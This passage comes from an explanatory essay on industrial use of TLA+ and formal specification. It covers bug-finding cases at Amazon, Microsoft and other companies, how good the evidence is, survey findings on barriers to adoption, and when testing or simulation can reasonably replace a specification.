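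The paper also describes a kind of failure that the engineers did not know how to find with a specification. When a server slows down briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, which slows the server further. The design has no logical error and the system still makes progress, but too slowly for customers to use. TLA+ can express a limit on response time, but Amazon's disks and networks cannot guarantee that the limit will be met.

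### From TLA+ to P

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) reports that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it as Amazon extended formal methods beyond the first teams. The paper attributes this to the language's closeness to mathematics, which it also counts as a strength. The two or three weeks that the first users needed are a poor guide to how long an average engineer would take, because many of those users had sought TLA+ out or had a pressing problem to solve with it.

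Amazon therefore turned to P, which it has developed since 2019. Most Amazon developers already build services that send each other messages, so P's state machines are familiar to them.

The paper's main example is S3. A program that replaced a file there and immediately read it back could once get the old version. To fix this, the S3 team had to make several difficult changes to the protocols behind the index of file locations. The team modelled the new design in P and removed several design errors early in development. Teams working on DynamoDB, EBS, the Aurora database and the computing service EC2 have also used P. Amazon has since built PObserve, a tool that compares logs from running systems with their P specifications.

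The 2025 paper has no table of line counts and bug counts like the earlier one. It shows that P spread to many important services, but gives no way to compare P's results with those of TLA+. It also returns to the retry problem, listing failures of this kind among the most important causes of cloud services becoming unavailable. It describes studying them mainly with simulation, sometimes reusing an existing TLA+ or P model.

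### Bugs at other companies

Most other reports are much shorter. Lamport's page, which the TLA+ Foundation now maintains, collects several from engineers at Microsoft, Oracle and elsewhere. One Microsoft team, purely to practise PlusCal, specified a lock-free data structure that it had designed carefully, reviewed thoroughly and tested under load for many days. To the team's surprise, the model checker reported a safety violation.

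Chuck Thacker and an intern at Microsoft found a bug in the memory protocol of the Xbox 360 games console while modelling it in TLA+. IBM, which supplied the chips, first replied that the bug could not happen. A couple of weeks later, IBM agreed that the bug was real and that its tests would have missed it. According to Thacker, the chips would have locked up after about four hours of use, and the console would almost certainly have missed its Christmas launch.

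Jason Gustafson modelled the replication protocol of Kafka, which stores and passes on streams of messages, and found four cases that could have lost data. His first attempt at a repair contained another subtle bug. He thinks the developers probably wouldn't have caught it until much later without model checking. As with Munteanu's algorithm at Amazon, experienced people had understood the problem and still got the solution wrong, so checking a repair may be as valuable as finding the original bug.

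The Elasticsearch case is unusual because the failure predicted by a formal model seems to have happened. David Turner wrote a TLA+ model of part of this search engine and found a bug in version 6.2 that nobody had yet run into. The developers fixed it in version 6.3. Later, a user still on 6.2.4 reported a strange concurrency bug, which an investigation traced to the exact case Turner had found.

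Oracle's cloud division has used TLA+ since 2015 and has written hundreds of specifications covering dozens of services. Its engineers also use TLA+ to look for bugs in existing systems with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Lamport's page gives no total for the bugs they have found.

### Making systems faster

An optimisation often removes a safeguard, such as a lock or a rule about the order of messages. This allows behaviours that the old design ruled out and that the engineers may never have considered. If they have a checked model, they can make the change in the model first and rerun the model checker.

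After TLC had found two bugs in Fan Zhang's model of the S3 network algorithm and confirmed her fixes, she used the model to try new features and optimisations. TLC showed that some of them would have introduced bugs. Newcombe modelled a replication system that another engineer had designed, and understood it well enough to propose a change that made writes much faster. Newcombe and colleagues write that Amazon made some optimisations its engineers would not have dared to try without a model checker.

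The 2025 paper gives a figure for one such change. In the Aurora database, some transactions involve several machines, which must all agree before the transaction commits. Engineers modelled the commit protocol in P and TLA+ and saw that they could reduce its messages from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any safety property. If every message takes equally long, a commit spends a quarter less time waiting for the network. Amazon's engineers also used a proof tool called HOL Light to show that their RSA encryption code was still correct after changes that raised its throughput by up to 94% on one of the company's processors.

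Intel's engineers used TLC to judge how much complexity an optimisation would add, as well as whether it was safe. Over several months, they tried additions to their protocol and noted how many more states each one made reachable. More states meant a more complicated design, so they generally considered only changes that added few. A recent graduate who had learned TLA+ within weeks later took a significant optimisation from whiteboard to checked model in six weeks.

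Engineers at MongoDB worked similarly on a protocol for changing which servers belong to a running cluster. They report that model checking let them explore optimisations faster and more aggressively than they could have by hand.

Engineers can measure the benefit of an optimisation more easily than that of an avoided bug, because they can time the system before and after. But none of these reports can show how many of the changes a careful team would have made safely without a model.

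### Understanding a design

Microsoft used TLA+ mainly to understand Cosmos DB, its globally distributed database. Earlier TLA+ work on the database had found a critical bug in a design for writing data in several locations, before anyone had written the code. In *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022) set out to describe only what customers may see when they read and write data, not how the database works inside. Their core specification has 390 lines, including comments, and took two person-months.

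Cosmos DB keeps copies of the data on many servers and offers five consistency levels, which determine how far a read may lag behind recent writes. The documentation said that at one of these levels, called consistent prefix, a customer would never see writes out of order, but the formal specification allowed it. Suppose there are five copies, and a write succeeds once three of them have it. A customer writes value A to copies 1, 2 and 3, and then value B to copies 1, 4 and 5. The next read goes to copy 5 and returns B, but the one after that goes to copy 2, which has not yet received B, and returns A. For single reads and writes, this level therefore guaranteed no more than the weakest level did, and Microsoft rewrote the description.

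The researchers also questioned 13 statements in the documentation about how consistency depends on a customer's region. Microsoft confirmed their reasoning for single reads and writes but kept the statements because they matter for transactions, which the model did not cover.

The specification also explained an outage that had affected thousands of Azure subscriptions over 28 days. One server wrote the details of a task to Cosmos DB and put the task in a queue. A second server took the task from the queue, looked up the details and found nothing. In its own investigation, Microsoft had blamed the delay between regions, because the errors became noticeable only after the two servers started using different regions.

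Hackett and colleagues found a more basic mistake. The database was set to session consistency, which guarantees that a client sees its earlier writes as long as it presents the token it received for them. The two servers did not share a token, so Cosmos DB did not guarantee that the second would see what the first had written. While both used the same region, the delay was usually too short to notice. When the researchers changed the model so that the first server passed its token to the second, the error disappeared. Microsoft's investigator agreed that the explanation made sense.

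The first drafts of this model were also wrong, because they treated a write as a single indivisible step. The researchers corrected this only when Rowe, who works on Cosmos DB, told them that some reads can see a write still in progress. The rewrite took two or three days. Nothing automatically connects the model to the database's code, so only a knowledgeable reader could find any remaining error of this kind.

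Specifications can clarify a design without revealing a bug. Munteanu's second specification at Amazon revealed none, but it resolved several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation. Brooker (2024), another of the Amazon engineers, writes that he focused heavily on correctness in 2015, but has also found TLA+ and P very valuable for thinking through designs faster before building them. Models for this purpose can be small. *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (Demirbas, 2026) recommends starting with 50 to 200 lines, at most about a tenth of the length of the Compaq specifications.

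Whoever writes the specification gains most of this understanding. Helwer has several times taken contracts of one to three months to specify a client's system in TLA+. *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (2025) describes how they tended to go. Helwer kept asking the developers about cases they had not considered, which led to useful changes. But the developers could not follow the notation and lost interest in the specification. Helwer left understanding the system better than anyone on the team. Helwer suspects that nobody looked at the specifications again, and now thinks it would work better to write them with one of the client's developers.

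### How good is the evidence?

The cases are good evidence that writing and checking specifications finds serious design errors that reviews and tests have missed. They come from many companies, and several of the engineers describe what they had already tried before TLC found the bug. In one small replication, Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff independently wrote quite different specifications of the same Amazon algorithm, and both found the same critical bug. But these cases can't show how often a specification is worth the effort, because nearly everyone who published a result had chosen the method and liked it.

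Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, searched for publications from 2013 to 2023. They started with 290 and kept 16 that described an industrial case in enough detail. All 16 reported benefits. Although a paper had to discuss drawbacks at least in part to qualify, the reviewers warn that their sample probably favours success stories, because very few papers are likely to be devoted to how TLA+ proved impractical. The papers also influence one another. Seven of the 16 cite Amazon's paper, and engineers at Huawei named it as a main reason for trying TLA+.

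Outsiders can check few of the results. Lamport writes that companies rarely talk about how they engineer their products and almost always keep their specifications private. Much of what he knows about Intel and Amazon came from personal contacts. The page that collects the cases invites readers to send in more, and people are more likely to do that after a success. Even a willing company may find its report hard to publish. In a note on the Compaq paper, Lamport recalls that the FM'99 conference asked for experience reports but rejected this one, and that one referee objected that it was an experience report rather than a scientific paper.

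Avoided bugs are also hard to value. The 35-step failure in DynamoDB might never have happened. Newcombe and colleagues reply that Amazon has seen many combinations of events at least as complicated, which is believable for services that handle more than a million requests a second. But this doesn't establish how likely that failure was or how much it would have cost. Beers's comparison at Intel uses actual bug counts, but the unit with the fewest bugs may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to TLA+, such as the skill of its designers.

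The reports do not compare TLA+ with an equal effort spent on another method, such as several more weeks of testing with simulated failures. The closest comparison is from Rath, who judged that his TLA+ work on DynamoDB took less time than his informal proofs and was more reliable. However, he wrote the proofs first, so he already knew the design well when he began the specification.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether teams using TLA+ build better distributed systems than similar teams without it. Researchers have rarely run such studies on formal methods of any kind. In 2002, Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson reported that students who used formal methods wrote more correct programs than students who did not. Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, called the study the first quasi-experiment on the subject but found several problems with it. For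 example, the students in the formal methods group had volunteered to learn them, so they may have been better students already. Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in their *Response*, answered that many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and that the rest were inherent in an educational experiment. Berry and Tichy also mention an earlier industrial case study, by Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton, which was inconclusive.

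## How many engineers use it, and what stops the others?

Nobody has a reliable count of the engineers who use TLA+. The most concrete figure comes from *TLA+ at AWS* (Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, 2023), which reports that a search of Amazon's code repositories found more than 100 models, belonging to S3, DynamoDB, EBS, the computing service Lambda and several internal services. Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten systems when they wrote their first paper about it, and on 14 by the time the paper was published, according to Lamport's *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*.

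The number of models doesn't show how many engineers use TLA+, though. One engineer can write several, and it's hard to tell from a search which models a team still relies on and which somebody wrote while learning the language. Amazon also adopted TLA+ unusually early, so its numbers are a poor guide to other companies. Public specifications on GitHub would be a poor guide too, because they include exercises and student projects but few industrial ones, which companies almost always keep private.

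The TLA+ community also surveys its own members, as in tlaplus' *TLA+ Surveys* (2022). Such a survey can describe people already interested in the language, but it cannot measure what share of all engineers they make up. Bögli and colleagues found only 16 well-described industrial cases in a decade of publications, and they say there is little knowledge about how TLA+ is used in practice.

The little evidence available suggests that a very small share of engineers use TLA+. Wayne guessed that every TLA+ expert in the world would fit into a large school bus. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018, revised 2020) cites an estimate of 23 million software practitioners worldwide. One percent of them would be 230,000 people, and no published figure for TLA+ users comes anywhere near that.

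### What the surveys found

Four surveys cover the barriers to adopting formal methods, though none is about TLA+ in particular. Davis interviewed 31 people at nine companies and agencies in American aerospace for *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013). A poster on the same interviews, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, gives the number of comments in each category. Gleirscher and Marmsoler received 216 responses to an online questionnaire that ran from August 2017 to March 2019. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 prominent specialists to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 replied, including three Turing Award winners. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool that checks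 models of embedded systems and generates code from them.

| Survey | Method | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | Interviews with open questions | Of 120 comments: education 27, tools 20, schedules, contracts and staffing 16; cost came last with 6 |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Seven listed obstacles to rate for difficulty | Scalability first, skills and education second; maintaining proofs last |
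| Garavel and colleagues | 17 listed reasons, of which experts could choose up to 12 | Lack of training 71.5%, limited academic tools 66.9%, poor fit with the design process 66.9%, steep learning curve 63.8%, reluctant developers 62.3% |
| Chiari and colleagues | Interviews, sorted into themes | Not ranked: expressive power, changes to workflow, scalability, limits of the tool, kinds of error it misses |

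Lack of training comes first or second in all three rankings, even though the researchers asked in different ways, so this is probably the most solid result here. However, it doesn't settle the cause. The lack of training may be partly a result of low use, if universities teach little of the subject because few employers ask for it.

The samples are a bigger problem. Davis chose people with a known interest or experience in formal methods, and 11 of the 31 worked for Davis's own employer, Rockwell Collins. Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised in specialist groups and mailing lists, and estimate that only 1 to 2% of the people they reached responded. Of those who responded, 72% had used formal methods in an academic setting and 50% in practice. The vendor of Dezyne picked the candidates for Chiari's interviews and employs one of the paper's authors. These samples are unlikely to include engineers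 at cloud companies who heard about TLA+ and decided not to use it.

Only 27% of Garavel's experts chose the answer that formal methods cost too much for no immediate benefit. Cost may have ranked low because people who have already invested in a method are likely to rate its cost differently from people who haven't. Wayne wrote his essay after reading a question on a programmers' forum about why so few people use formal methods, and most of the answers there complained about expense or remarked that a website is not an aeroplane.

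Gleirscher and Marmsoler's results also depend on the seven obstacles they listed, which did not include time or money. Several respondents added a lack of resources, poor fit with existing processes and a lack of convincing evidence, but the questionnaire had no way to rank these additions.

Some answers in Davis's study also have little to do with cloud services. Eleven of the comments concerned certification, which aerospace software must get from an authority. An engineer at Amazon or MongoDB doesn't need a regulator's approval to replace a replication protocol.

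### States instead of instructions

Many Amazon engineers found TLA+ hard because it resembles mathematics more than programming. For example, a programmer who reads `Publish` in the DNS model will look for the code that calls it, but no such code exists.

The programmer will also expect a variable to keep its value until an instruction changes it, and so may forget to list it as `UNCHANGED`. TLC catches this mistake because it stops with an error if an action leaves a variable's next value undefined. But it cannot detect that an engineer has pictured one process running from top to bottom and left out the interruptions.

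PlusCal is easier to start with, but its users still have to write expressions in TLA+, and they often have to read the TLA+ translation to see exactly what their code means, as Newcombe and colleagues note in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*.

Choosing what to leave out is harder to learn than notation. Newcombe and colleagues call it a special skill that takes thoughtful practice. Programmers get constant feedback on missing detail because a program without it doesn't run, but a model without it can still pass every check, as the first TLA+ translation of the DNS race did. One of the Dezyne users worried, "Am I modelling the right thing?" Chiari and colleagues also cite 2001 interviews by Colin Snook and Rachel Harrison, in which practitioners said finding the right abstractions was the hardest part of the work. Learning the language was generally not a problem for them, but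 they had all stayed with formal methods, so this doesn't contradict Amazon's experience with a wider group.

### Finding the properties

Engineers also have to write down what the system is for, and most have little practice at this. Wayne's example is a program that should distinguish parks from birds. A few pictures can easily explain the task to a person, but a formal specification needs a definition. Wayne observes that many recent successes in proving code correct involve software with an obvious requirement, such as a compiler that must never translate a program wrongly.

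Newcombe and colleagues describe how engineers usually design a distributed system for the case in which nothing fails, then list what could go wrong, almost always stopping well before they reach the very rare combinations. With TLA+, engineers instead have to start by stating what must go right. The model checker can then try the failures in any order, including orders nobody would have listed.

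Even engineers who know what they want to specify may write a formula that means something else. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, whose "always" and "eventually" correspond to `[]` and `<>` in TLA+. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed.

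The researchers first had 90 students at an American university write and answer questions, and used the results to build a test. They gave the test to 57 students from the next year's course and a shorter version to 29 researchers, who had all seen the logic before. Finally, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

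| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Put an English sentence into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

People therefore did worst at the task that the author of a specification has to perform. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". In the DNS model, this could make a check useless. Suppose an engineer wants to require that plan 3, once live, stays live. With `=>` for "implies", the correct formula is the first of these:

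```
[](live = 3 => [](live = 3))
[](live = 3 => live = 3)
```

The second formula lacks the inner "always". It requires only that plan 3 is live whenever plan 3 is live, which is true of any system, so the faulty design passes. The outer "always" is just as easy to omit. Without it, `live \notin deleted` applies only to the first state, and the faulty design passes again. This omission does no harm if engineers enter the formula in TLC as an invariant, because TLC then checks it in every state. If they enter it as a temporal property, TLC checks it only in the first state.

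Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula changes it, the same expectation that makes `UNCHANGED` surprising. Others misread "until", an operator that TLA+ doesn't have, so the error rates don't apply directly to TLA+. The students could check the syntax of their formulas but were told not to use a tool to check the meaning, and each researcher answered only two writing questions. An engineer using TLC would notice some of these errors, particularly the ones that make a correct design fail, but TLC doesn't report an error when a formula is too weak.

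### Syntax, tools and teaching

In *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*, Brooker writes that after a decade of using TLA+, he still dislikes its syntax. He finds it pleasant to read, but considers the rules about spaces odd and some operators needlessly strange. Printed documentation uses mathematical symbols such as ∃, but engineers have to type `\E`, and he found this mismatch surprisingly difficult as a beginner. He once tried and failed to persuade Lamport to adopt a syntax like that of the programming language Scheme. Amazon's engineers included no TLA+ code in their 2015 paper because they thought it might put readers off.

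A related problem is that nobody was clearly responsible for the tools. Two thirds of Garavel's experts blamed academic tools that are limited and not professionally maintained. Asked who should fix this, 36% wanted universities to build only prototypes and leave the rest to industry, while 39% thought the market was too small for companies and wanted universities to do the work. Davis reported in 2013 that most research money went into making tools handle larger problems, while fixes for outdated interfaces and poor connections to other development tools went unfunded. Of the five people who complained that tools were not user-friendly, three named no other barrier.

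Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are the founding members of the TLA+ Foundation, which was set up within the Linux Foundation to improve the tools and encourage commercial use, according to Microsoft Research's *TLA+ Foundation aims to bring math-based software modeling to the mainstream*. In 2025 Helwer had been working on the tools for six months, paid by the foundation. In *The current state of TLA⁺ development* (2025), he argues that almost everything people want from TLA+ depends on first making its tools easier to develop, and that old code is a large part of what makes this hard.

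Few engineers study formal methods at university. According to Chiari and colleagues, the 2023 curriculum guidelines from the main American computing societies do not make formal methods a required area. Garavel and colleagues write that courses are shrinking at many universities, probably because people consider them too difficult. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, write that even graduates of leading universities have rarely learned basic formal reasoning.

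They observe that many experienced developers of distributed systems who join Amazon have never come across deterministic simulation either. This technique runs the real code with controlled timing and failures and requires no unfamiliar notation, so developers' unfamiliarity with it counts against blaming mathematics alone for the slow adoption of formal methods.

### Deadlines and incidents that never happen

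Engineers have to spend time learning TLA+ before they know whether it will help. Even keen engineers need between a few days and a few weeks, during which they produce no code that a customer could use. One of Garavel's experts described company cultures as hostile to anything that adds quality without yielding a product. In Davis's study, 16 comments concerned schedules, contracts and changes of staff. The five users and three managers of users were not worried about these things, perhaps because the problem shrinks once a team has started, or because teams that have the problem never start.

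The benefit is then hard to see. A failing test shows the real program going wrong, whereas a counterexample shows a design going wrong after, say, 35 steps, and a colleague can always reply that this would never happen. Once the engineer has corrected the design, nobody will observe the failure, so the engineer has no outage to point to when a manager asks what the two weeks achieved. Participants in Davis's interviews commented seven times that decision makers see no advantage over testing.

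Engineers who have already suffered a bad failure are especially likely to adopt TLA+. Brooker found that it appealed most to colleagues who believed software could be correct, doubted they could get it right unaided, and didn't want to fix it again. Some others thought trying to make software correct was hopeless, and some had not yet had enough trouble to think they needed help.

### Wayne's explanation

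Wayne separates two histories that people usually treat as one. The first is the history of proving code correct, which is a technical problem. Programmers initially wrote these proofs by hand, often with errors. By the early 1970s, researchers were using theorem provers, programs that check proofs but take a lot of expertise to use. Automated solvers have made the work much easier since about 2006, when Microsoft released one called Z3, but it is still slow and specialised.

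Checking designs is much easier, since a model checker needs no proof and produces counterexamples. Wayne therefore thinks its low use is a social problem, because people don't see the point. Part of the reason is that most specification languages have no tool that generates the program from the design or confirms that the two agree, and programmers distrust anything that can stop matching the code. They neglect comments, diagrams and wikis for the same reason. Wayne also finds that programmers believe their existing pseudocode, diagrams and tests are good enough. He suspects ordinary conservatism too, because advocates of test-driven development and static typing complain about the same resistance.

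Wayne doubts two other popular explanations. He doubts that agile development, which discourages detailed design in advance, drove out formal specification, because many opponents of agile he has met reject formal methods about as readily as its supporters do. He also doubts that formal methods failed to spread because they promised too much and disappointed everyone, which can't explain much if most programmers have never heard of them. Wayne teaches TLA+ and Alloy for a living and discloses this as a bias.

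The surveys support part of this account. More than half of the experts in Garavel's survey said the obstacles included reluctant developers, unaware managers and companies that give too little attention to quality. Newcombe and colleagues report the distrust that Wayne describes. They write that engineers usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the TLA+ design, and that they themselves answered "we do not know".

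Other answers, such as a steep learning curve and inadequate tools, fit less well because they are not failures to see the point. Among the practitioners Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed, users of model checking were the most likely to call scalability a tough problem, so design checking has technical difficulties of its own. Four of the seven Dezyne users, however, thought the tool scaled well, mainly because they could split a system into components and check each one separately.

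But the surveys can't really test Wayne's main claim. People who see no point in formal methods rarely answer them, and the questions mostly combine proofs about code with checks of designs, which Wayne separates. Amazon is a better test because engineers there had heard about TLA+ and had colleagues who could show them results.

### How TLA+ spread at Amazon

Newcombe came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper on the consensus algorithm Paxos. He failed to persuade his colleagues until Rath used it to find the bugs in DynamoDB. The two then gave a talk to other Amazon engineers, which they called "Debugging Designs" because they reasoned that engineers think about debugging rather than verification. They described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" for the same reason, and at first didn't mention that TLA stands for Temporal Logic of Actions.

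A team working on S3 asked for help as soon as it had seen the talk. It already needed a way to check a new network algorithm, which existed as a set of large, complicated diagrams. The team had been thinking of writing a Java program to try out every possible execution, which would in effect have been a model checker for a single design. Instead, Zhang wrote two versions of a specification in a couple of weeks.

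Brooker also attended the talk. Around 2011 he worked on the part of EBS that compares the actual state of disks with what customers have asked for and corrects any differences. The code would work for months, and then a network failure would set off a burst of strange bugs. The team spent a day drawing all the states and transitions on a whiteboard, which simplified the code considerably, but Brooker wanted to know whether the transitions always led to the right state. He had already tried Alloy and Spin by the time of the talk the following year.

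After Zhang's success, managers recommended TLA+ to other S3 teams, and she helped their engineers write their first specifications while she was still fairly new to it. By 2015 senior executives were encouraging teams to write TLA+ specifications for new features and major changes, and managers set aside time for this in their annual plans. An engineer at Amazon who wanted to try TLA+ could therefore see that it had worked for colleagues, ask someone for help and sometimes use scheduled work time, which removed several of the obstacles above.

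Even so, TLA+ did not become routine. In 2023, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche described its use as still "grassroots and ad hoc". In their account, an engineer with a hard problem typically hears about TLA+, learns it alone in less than a week, fixes the protocol and moves on. They add "survival bias?" in brackets on their slide, since a search for models would miss the engineers who gave up. They also list the difficulty of keeping models up to date with changing code as a weakness of TLA+.

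Amazon's experience suggests that Wayne is right about the first obstacle but not about all of them. Many engineers there started using TLA+ once they were shown why it was useful, but many of those who came later still struggled with the language. Amazon then moved to P, which has a more familiar notation. The S3 team used P for a change released in 2020, three years before the log-checking tool PObserve existed. The more familiar language was apparently enough to win over at least one important team, even though nothing yet connected the design to the code.

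## When is it reasonable to do without a formal specification?

Engineers who understand TLA+ and have time to use it can still reasonably decide against it. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Most failures have simpler causes than a flawed protocol.
2. Cheaper methods find many of the remaining bugs.
3. Requirements change too quickly for a specification to keep up.
4. Many services can tolerate errors and repair them afterwards.

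All four are true of a great deal of software. They are weaker for the kind of protocol that people usually specify in TLA+.

### Most failures have simpler causes

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 severe, user-reported failures in five widely used systems: the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and MapReduce, which processes large amounts of data. The researchers studied the reports, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 of them. They called 48 of the failures catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost data or access to the system.

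In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. In 35% of the failures, the mistake was trivial, such as ignoring the error or shutting down the whole cluster because of it. One handler that contained little more than the comment "TODO" brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake. Writing a specification is a slow way to find an empty error handler, and a TLA+ model would normally leave the handler out.

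Yuan and colleagues also found that unit tests, short automated tests that a developer can run on one machine, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures. But a test for a known failure is much easier to write than a test for one that nobody has seen yet. Most of the failures needed at least two events, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered.

One failure in HBase closely resembles Kleppmann's stalled client. A server lost its connection, and the master server assumed it was dead and began recovering the server's data from its log. The server came back, started a new log and accepted more writes. The master then gave the server's data to another machine, but had recovered only the old log, so the new writes were lost. The developers' test for this failure is a few lines long, but someone had to think of this sequence of events before writing it. A model checker can search for such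 sequences, and the study suggests small models would often be enough, since 98% of the failures needed no more than three machines.

Later studies of cloud incidents also find that most causes lie outside protocol design. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu et al., 2019) examined severe incidents at Microsoft Azure over six months in 2018. Software bugs caused 112 of them, about 40%. Of these 112, 31% involved mishandled faults, and 21% arose because components disagreed about the format of some data. Only 13% involved timing, about 5% of all severe incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) attributed 27% of severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services to infrastructure problems such as worn-out hardware, 25% to configuration and 22% to bugs in code.

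However, Azure's engineers already used TLA+ and special tools for concurrency bugs, so the Azure figures cover only bugs that these checks missed. There is little public evidence from other companies. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) found that configuration errors were the leading cause in outage reports from Azure and Google Cloud, but nearly 46% of the outages had no stated cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) left Amazon out of its collection of incident reports because Amazon had published only 17.

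These studies give a good reason to test error handlers before learning TLA+. They don't show that a team building a new replication protocol can skip the specification, because they count failures across whole systems and provide little evidence of how likely such a protocol is to be wrong.

### Cheaper methods find many of the remaining bugs

Several kinds of testing go well beyond an ordinary test suite without requiring TLA+.

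In deterministic simulation, all the servers of a system run inside one single-threaded program. The test framework replaces the clock and the network with simulated ones and decides which event happens next, usually with a random-number generator. Starting the generator from the same number repeats the run exactly, so an engineer can replay a failure. Brooker and Desai write that developers can also specify the order of events, such as one that has caused a bug before.

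The DNS race shows how well this can work and where it gets harder. If a simulator runs the faulty model with three plans and picks each step at random, with every possible step equally likely, about one run in 30 hits the race. If the clean-up spares four plans and there are seven in total, about one run in 560 hits it, so the race is still quick to find. But each further plan that the clean-up spares roughly halves the chance, because the simulator must once more happen to choose the Planner before the slow Enactor. If the clean-up spared 20 plans, the simulator would need tens of millions of runs. A tester could solve this by holding one Enactor back for a long time, but would have to think of doing so. TLC would find the race without that idea, provided the engineer had allowed at least 23 plans.

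Amazon's code no longer matched its design, so a simulation of the code could have found the race condition that a model of the design could not.

Fault injection means breaking parts of a real system on purpose, for example by stopping machines or making requests fail. It shows whether backups take over and error handlers work. Amazon's online store ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024, according to Brooker and Desai. The tester controls which fault occurs but not the exact order of other events, so the experiments can easily miss a rare race condition.

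Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them. The tester also needs a way to recognise a wrong answer. Amazon tested a version of Aurora that spreads data over many machines by generating random databases and queries and comparing its results with those of the ordinary version.

Jepsen, a tool by Kyle Kingsbury, tests a real database from the outside. Several clients read and write at once while Jepsen cuts network connections, pauses programs or changes clocks. It records each operation's start time, end time and result. A checker then looks for an order of operations that fits both the results and the database's promises. No such order exists if, for example, two clients each add a line to a file and both receive confirmation, but a later read shows only one line.

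| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Design errors that need a rare order of events | Coding mistakes and anything left out of the model | Learning the language and writing the model |
| Deterministic simulation | Design and coding errors that depend on order | Orders it never tries and faults it doesn't imitate | Making all the code run in the simulator |
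| Fault injection | Backups and error handlers that don't work | Errors that need exact timing | Test machines, or some risk to customers |
| Fuzzing | Crashes and wrong answers on unusual inputs | Timing errors, unless it also varies the order | Computing time and a way to recognise errors |
| Jepsen | Broken promises about consistency | Errors that no client happens to observe | Setting up a cluster and stating what the database promises |

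No published study seems to compare the effort these methods take, so the last column is only a rough guide. The evidence that model checking finds bugs that testing misses comes from cases such as the 35-step failure in DynamoDB, which Rath's tests on a simulated network had not caught. Testing also comes later, when correcting a design error means rewriting code.

Testing does not always remove the need for a specification. Fuzzing and Jepsen both require a precise idea of the right answer. Brooker and Desai suggest that supplying those answers may be the most important use of formal specifications in Amazon's testing.

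### Requirements change too quickly

A detailed specification of a product that changes every month will soon be out of date. Even advocates of formal methods concede this. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, doubted that they would ever be widely used for fast-moving software such as web pages, where people tolerate occasional failures. Brooker (2024), in *Formal Methods*, says software such as user interfaces and pricing rules may need so much rework that designing it in advance gains little. He thinks formal design becomes more valuable as requirements depend more on the laws of physics and less on users' opinions.

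But parts of one product can change at very different speeds. An online shop can redesign its checkout page every week, while its database must never lose an order, even when messages arrive late. Brooker also points out that once other programs use a service, they come to depend on details that its developers never guaranteed. Changing the service then becomes much harder, which is a reason to settle its design early.

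Some sceptics argue that only quick releases can show what customers want, and that a correct program is worthless if nobody wants it. Wayne agrees that proving code correct doesn't show what customers want, but replies that formal methods still help later, once the team has found this out and needs the software to do it.

### Services can tolerate and repair errors

It may make little sense to spend weeks preventing an error that would disrupt customers for only ten minutes. Engineers often restore a service without correcting the bug. At Azure, they did so in 56% of the 112 incidents caused by bugs, for example by restarting the program or returning to an earlier version. In the generative-AI services that Chen and colleagues studied, about 20% of severe incidents ended on their own. Engineers ended 15% by undoing a recent change and only 8% by changing the code. *How to fight production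 incidents* (2023) covers 152 incidents, 22% of which were resolved by undoing a change.

Rolling back a program works less well when the program changes stored data, because returning to an earlier version does not restore a file that the newer version has overwritten.

The mechanisms that repair errors can also have bugs. HDFS keeps several copies of each data block and stops using a copy when a client reports that it is damaged. Yuan and colleagues describe a client with faulty memory, which made nearly every block it read appear damaged. HDFS accepted the client's reports without checking them and marked every copy of these blocks as bad, which caused massive data loss for all clients. Amazon's rollback record in the DynamoDB outage is another example.

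Even a repair mechanism that works as intended can make an outage worse. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) found that when many failures occurred together, a common policy of retrying requests reduced the success rate from 55.4% to 41.5%.

### Brooker's two essays

TLA+ could have found the error in HDFS, but only if somebody had thought to include a client that sends false reports. It is less suited to problems like the retries, which are about load and speed. Because of such problems, Brooker (2022) writes in *Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* that formal methods solve at most half of what he faces. Designers also need to know how long customers will wait, what a service will cost to run and how it will behave when overloaded, and they can't learn this by checking safety and liveness.

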